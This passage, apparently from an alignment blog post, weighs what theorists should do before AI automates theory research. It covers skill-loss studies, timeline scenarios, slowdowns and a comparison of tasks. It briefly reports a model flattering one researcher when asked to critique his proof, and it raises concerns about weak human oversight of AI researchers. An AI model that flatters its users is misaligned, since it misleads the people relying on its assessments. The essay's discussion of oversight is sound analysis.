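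Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of trials on arithmetic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, they gave people recruited online a series of fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and took it away without warning for the last three. In their better-controlled fraction trial, with 585 people analysed, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems, but that difference could easily have been chance. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Again, people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

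*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes similar results for logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was easy to get, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. It links a practice style associated with AI to slower improvement among most users, but not among those connected to the teams at two elite contests. That study is observational, and strong programmers may use AI differently. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the controlled experiments and finds that unaided ability is often unchanged or reduced, depending heavily on how people interact with the AI. Its conclusion is cautious because nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning at scale.

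These studies lasted minutes, apart from the one on programmers' records, and mostly measured people learning something for the first time. They provide little evidence on whether experienced theorists lose skill by delegating proofs. If AI overtakes human researchers within three years, most of its overseers will have trained before these tools could do much theory. Newcomers are more at risk, and they would make up more of the overseers if AI took longer to overtake human researchers.

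Overseers will have AI help too, but how well they do without it still matters, because the helper may share the weaknesses of the system that did the work. Conitzer and O'Donnell checked the proof with the same model that had written it. When they later asked it to criticise Conitzer's own proof, his copy tended to compliment him, while O'Donnell's praised him less and more often pointed out where Conitzer should be more precise.

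AFFINE, a seminar held near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, tried to teach alignment theory quickly. Its call for applications, *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, promised newcomers a deep understanding of some large pieces of the problem. The organisers expected AI to keep getting better at research on well-defined questions, so that progress would come to depend on people who "actually get the problem". They had too few good mentors for thirty participants, and teaching forces people to rethink what they know, so they built an app where participants listed topics they could explain to one another.

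The participants found it hard to stop producing things. Halfway through, the organisers told everyone that they were focusing far too much on output that others could easily judge and not enough on the problem itself. A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 8.6 out of 10 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organisers gave such numbers little weight, and people are often poor judges of how much they have learned. A future seminar could give participants AI-written theory with deliberate errors in it, before and after the seminar, and count how many more they caught the second time.

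## Which foundational work to do before automation

A theorist planning the next year could look for definitions, prove lemmas, write up old failures, teach a newcomer, or drop theory for something more urgent. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie raised the last option in a comment under Nesov's post. He agreed that half a paper on decision theory would help a future AI researcher more than no paper, but asked how much more, and what people would give up to write it.

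### Segerie's objection

Segerie thinks short timelines make long-horizon research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. Deep theory takes time away from experiments on current and imminent AI systems, and from governance, policy and coordination. He also isn't sure that agent foundations research is heading in the right direction, and if it isn't, handing it to AI systems might entrench bad ideas. He suspects motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on slow theory would like to hear that it still matters.

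He doesn't explain where the factor of ten comes from. Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that everyone should switch to experiments. Suppose a theorist believes that on long timelines a year of her theory is worth four years of the experiments she could do instead. On short timelines it is worth 0.4 years of them. If p is the probability that timelines are short, her theory is worth 4(1 − p) + 0.4p on average, which is more than 1 as long as p is below about 83%. If she thinks theory is worth only twice as much as experiments on long timelines, she should switch once p passes 56%. If experiments are worth twice as much on short timelines as on long ones, the first threshold drops from 83% to 65%.

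The case for switching to experiments has weakened since Segerie wrote in April 2025, because AI systems now do many of them. In March 2026, Africa predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that within 6 to 12 months AI would do nearly all the specified technical work in alignment, such as implementing a published method or running an experiment with set parameters. The agents in Anthropic's August study were already doing this kind of work. A theorist who retrained as an experimenter this year might spend most of the year learning a job that AI was taking over. Experiments are still worth doing, but one more human beginner wouldn't add much.

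Segerie's point about policy is harder to answer, since AI agents aren't doing policy work for anyone. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, a March 2026 post about problems that would remain even if alignment were solved, objects that researchers assume direct research is the right response. It argues that if this research is too slow for short timelines, they should compare it with pausing frontier AI development, or with building human-level AI assistants first and using them to solve the problems. Nesov's plan is a version of the second option, but he never compares it with a pause.

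A talented mathematician may be bad at politics. A commenter under Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project thinks a brilliant AI researcher should do research and a brilliant evangelist should recruit people. So Segerie's point about lost time applies mainly to theorists who would also be good at policy, and to anyone who spends their time proving routine lemmas when timelines are short.

The worry about entrenching bad ideas is more a reason for theorists to be selective about what they hand over than a reason to hand over nothing. Knight Lee, another commenter under Nesov's post, asked whether the argument also covers crazy ideas, such as emulating a brain without scanning it. ChristianKl replied that it is still key to distinguish good ideas from bad ones. Nesov's argument doesn't make this distinction, and on its face it supports any half-developed idea.

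Segerie's remedy is to leave AI systems less but better guidance. Mis-Understandings similarly advises leaving a way to verify an approach and early evidence that it can work. For a theorist, both mean having AI systems try to break a definition before she builds on it.

Mis-Understandings also warned that the plan only works for approaches that suit both people and AI. People might make progress on work that they can't easily hand over to AI, such as work that is hard to explain or judge, because they should trust an AI researcher's good faith less than a human's. David Manheim replied that people could still use AI to investigate such things, though the bar would be higher. Definitions of agency are very hard to judge, so the bar for them might rule out most of what a theorist would like to delegate.

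Theorists have a motive to believe Nesov, but everyone in alignment, including experimenters, has a motive to believe in their own work. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can argue their way to any conclusion about it and will tend to prefer the one in which their own work is good. How a theorist responds to Nesov's argument is probably a better test of her sincerity. It gives her reasons to write more down, prove fewer lemmas by hand and look for faults in her own definitions. If she accepts the argument and changes nothing, she was probably looking for an excuse to keep working as before.

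### Getting into a position to supervise

Nikola Jurkovic gives more practical advice in a comment on the same post. He expects a period when AI agents are very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and leading AI companies are eager to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. People without recognisable credentials or good relations with those companies are less likely to get the jobs. He also advises researchers to earn credibility for their research direction and to put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort.

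Jurkovic notes that some of this advice conflicts, because a big engineering project may be the best way to impress people. The conflict has eased since he wrote. A theorist can now have agents build a small demonstration in a few days, which might earn some credibility without taking a year.

The period he described seems to have begun, but it hasn't helped theorists much yet. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to teams working on compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These are all existing staff, and none of the teams seems likely to work on agent foundations. Someone who wants to supervise agents working on a theory of agency may do better at an organisation like Resolution, or by paying for a few agents and supervising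 them alone.

### Seven tasks compared

The table compares seven things a theorist could do now. The third column shows what remains useful if the whole research direction turns out to be a mistake.

| Task | Can AI redo it cheaply? | What survives a wrong direction? | Is the value in the text or the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding definitions | No. AI can suggest dozens, but people have to judge which one fits | Little, apart from the reasons it failed | Text, since anyone can build on a definition |
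| Stating problems | Partly. AI can sharpen the wording but can't know why someone asked | Often the question, which other approaches can take up | Text |
| Proving lemmas | Yes, often for less than $500 each | Almost nothing | Person, who learns how the definition behaves |
| Formalising known results in Lean | Yes, and AI can tidy them up afterwards | The general mathematics | Text, though the person learns to read formal statements |
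| Recording failed approaches | No, if nobody published them | Nearly all of it, since it helps explain the mistake | Text |
| Training people | No. AI can tutor, but learning still takes months or years | Much of it, because people can change direction | Person |
| Testing a theory on current models | Mostly. AI can run the test, but a person should decide what would count against the theory | All of it, since the test may be how people notice | Text, if someone publishes the test |

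Recording failed approaches does well on every criterion and takes the least work. Most theorists could write up what they tried, and why they gave up, in a few weeks. Nobody else knows this, and some of them will forget it or leave the field, so it makes sense for them to do it first, whatever else they plan.

Formalising known results and proving routine lemmas are the least worthwhile work to do before automation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within about a week of its release. If AI can shorten a proof that much in a week, a theorist gains very little by spending a month on elegant Lean code. But a person can have a proof without understanding the mathematics. Mint reports that Alpöge released his proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

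It is hardest to decide whether definitions should come before automation, because they could be worth more than everything else in the table, but most of them will probably be wrong. Africa thinks most alignment agendas are stuck on turning vague concerns into precise questions. Three of the five agendas he considered say explicitly that they haven't found the right questions. He expects AI to roughly double the speed of this work as a brainstorming partner, and doesn't expect a bigger change before about September 2027.

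He admits that the quantitative evidence for this is thin, and another of his estimates has held up poorly. He thought automation of theory might lag experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months, but eight months later Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. He may still be right about definitions, but theorists can't count on having until September 2027.

Africa also says he could be wrong if someone built a tool that rapidly turned a formal definition into predictions that experimenters could test. People could then check definitions much faster, and AI systems could probably find them faster too. Building such a tool for agent foundations might be worth more than another definition, and it would provide the early evidence that Mis-Understandings wanted, regardless of which definition proved best.

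Training people depends on the other tasks more than the table suggests. According to the comment under Ord's essay, interesting research also attracts people who want to do it, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. A senior theorist who stops doing theory to teach it may therefore soon have no students. This is one reason to keep proving a few lemmas by hand with a student, even though AI would do it faster.

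### 2027, 2035 and 2045

The order of these tasks depends on how much time is left. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo adopted a baseline scenario in which the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, happens in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thinks many people have overreacted to the report. He advises readers to be ready both for 2027 to go crazy and for things to still look mostly normal in 2029.

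Forethought compares scenarios in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It asks how much a given effort would achieve in each scenario, leaving aside how likely each one is. In the 2027 scenario, it expects a fast takeoff and little time to use human-level AI workers before superintelligence arrives. This is a problem for Nesov's argument, which depends on a gap between AI that can do theory and AI that is dangerous. Forethought expects that gap to be wider in the later scenarios.

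A theorist who expects automation in 2027 should therefore produce only what an AI system could use immediately, such as records of failed attempts and problem statements with their known false solutions. Quick tests on current models also fit, since agents can run them in days. There is no longer time to train a new doctoral student, but an experienced mathematician might learn enough in six months to be a useful overseer. It is still worth spending a few weeks looking for a new definition with an AI system's help. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, so the AI systems that are best at proving theorems may be poor at continuing work that people leave them.

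In the 2035 scenario, people may have a long period in which they can hire human-level AI researchers, and Forethought points out that money buys such workers far more easily than human ones. Nesov's argument depends on roughly these conditions. Training people becomes the first priority because newcomers have time to become experts, and definitions come second. Problem statements written this year would be somewhat less valuable, since theorists would have eight more years and better AI to rewrite them.

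Forethought thinks that researchers who can start direct work at once should plausibly focus on the short 2027 scenario, and that funders should focus on one closer to 2035. The advice to researchers rests on a rough calculation by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. Each estimated the value of a future without AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities that people also avoid extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures to reflect well. Taylor got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill got 0.044 and 0.068. By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 30–50% more in 2035. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more impact there.

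Someone who runs safety tests on next month's models might well manage that. A theorist with ten years of work ahead of her almost certainly can't, so she should mostly aim at 2035 unless she thinks 2027 is much more likely. Taylor and MacAskill don't put much faith in the numbers and say they might have ranked things differently on another day.

Forethought expects China and the United States to be about equally likely to lead by 2045, and today's companies may have lost their position well before then. Good relations with Anthropic or OpenAI, which Jurkovic recommends, would then be much less useful. Published theory would keep its value better because researchers anywhere can read it. Forethought also thinks that building up AI safety research in China is useful mainly on longer timelines, and a theorist could contribute by teaching there.

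In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney adds that people should specialise according to their position, even if they all have the same beliefs. Employees of AI companies and officials in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Among theorists, those who already know the field and its failures have the most to write down this year, while a first-year student has almost nothing and might as well learn the subject properly in case timelines extend to 2035.

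### If developers slow down on purpose

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller internal research continues, according to UA.News.

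Six weeks is too short to train anyone, and probably too short to find a good definition. But it helps a theorist who already has thirty conjectures written in Lean, because agents could attempt all of them several times before January. The effect of a longer slowdown would depend on what people restricted.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers two forms of slowdown. Governments could limit the inputs to AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. Alternatively, companies could keep building models but test them for longer before release, which doesn't slow capabilities. Longer testing would do little for theorists, because the companies would already have the models the theorists were waiting for.

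Limits on automated AI research might also stop AI systems from doing alignment research, since much of it looks like ordinary machine learning. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one of Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers would have to define which research such a law covers. Theory should be easier to exempt than most alignment research, because a theorem about agents can be proved without training a model. If lawmakers did exempt it, companies with idle agents would have a reason to assign some of them to theory, and a well-prepared theory agenda would become more valuable.

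OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. This might be the best arrangement for human overseers, because they would have longer to catch up with their AI researchers' concepts before the next system introduced stranger ones.

A slowdown of several years would resemble the 2035 scenario, but with much better AI available from the start. Theorists could hand the proofs over to AI, spend their time on definitions, and test those definitions on systems close to the ones they worry about. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that restraint matters because safety progress takes time, and that automated alignment research helps a lot with that progress. If a research agenda were ready to hand over, people could start using that time in the first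 week of the slowdown.

Training new theorists would still be the hardest part to improvise, since they could spend most of a pause learning the theory from the few people able to teach it. Keeping a few dozen theorists in practice costs little compared with almost anything else in AI, and it has to happen before anyone knows whether there will be a pause.
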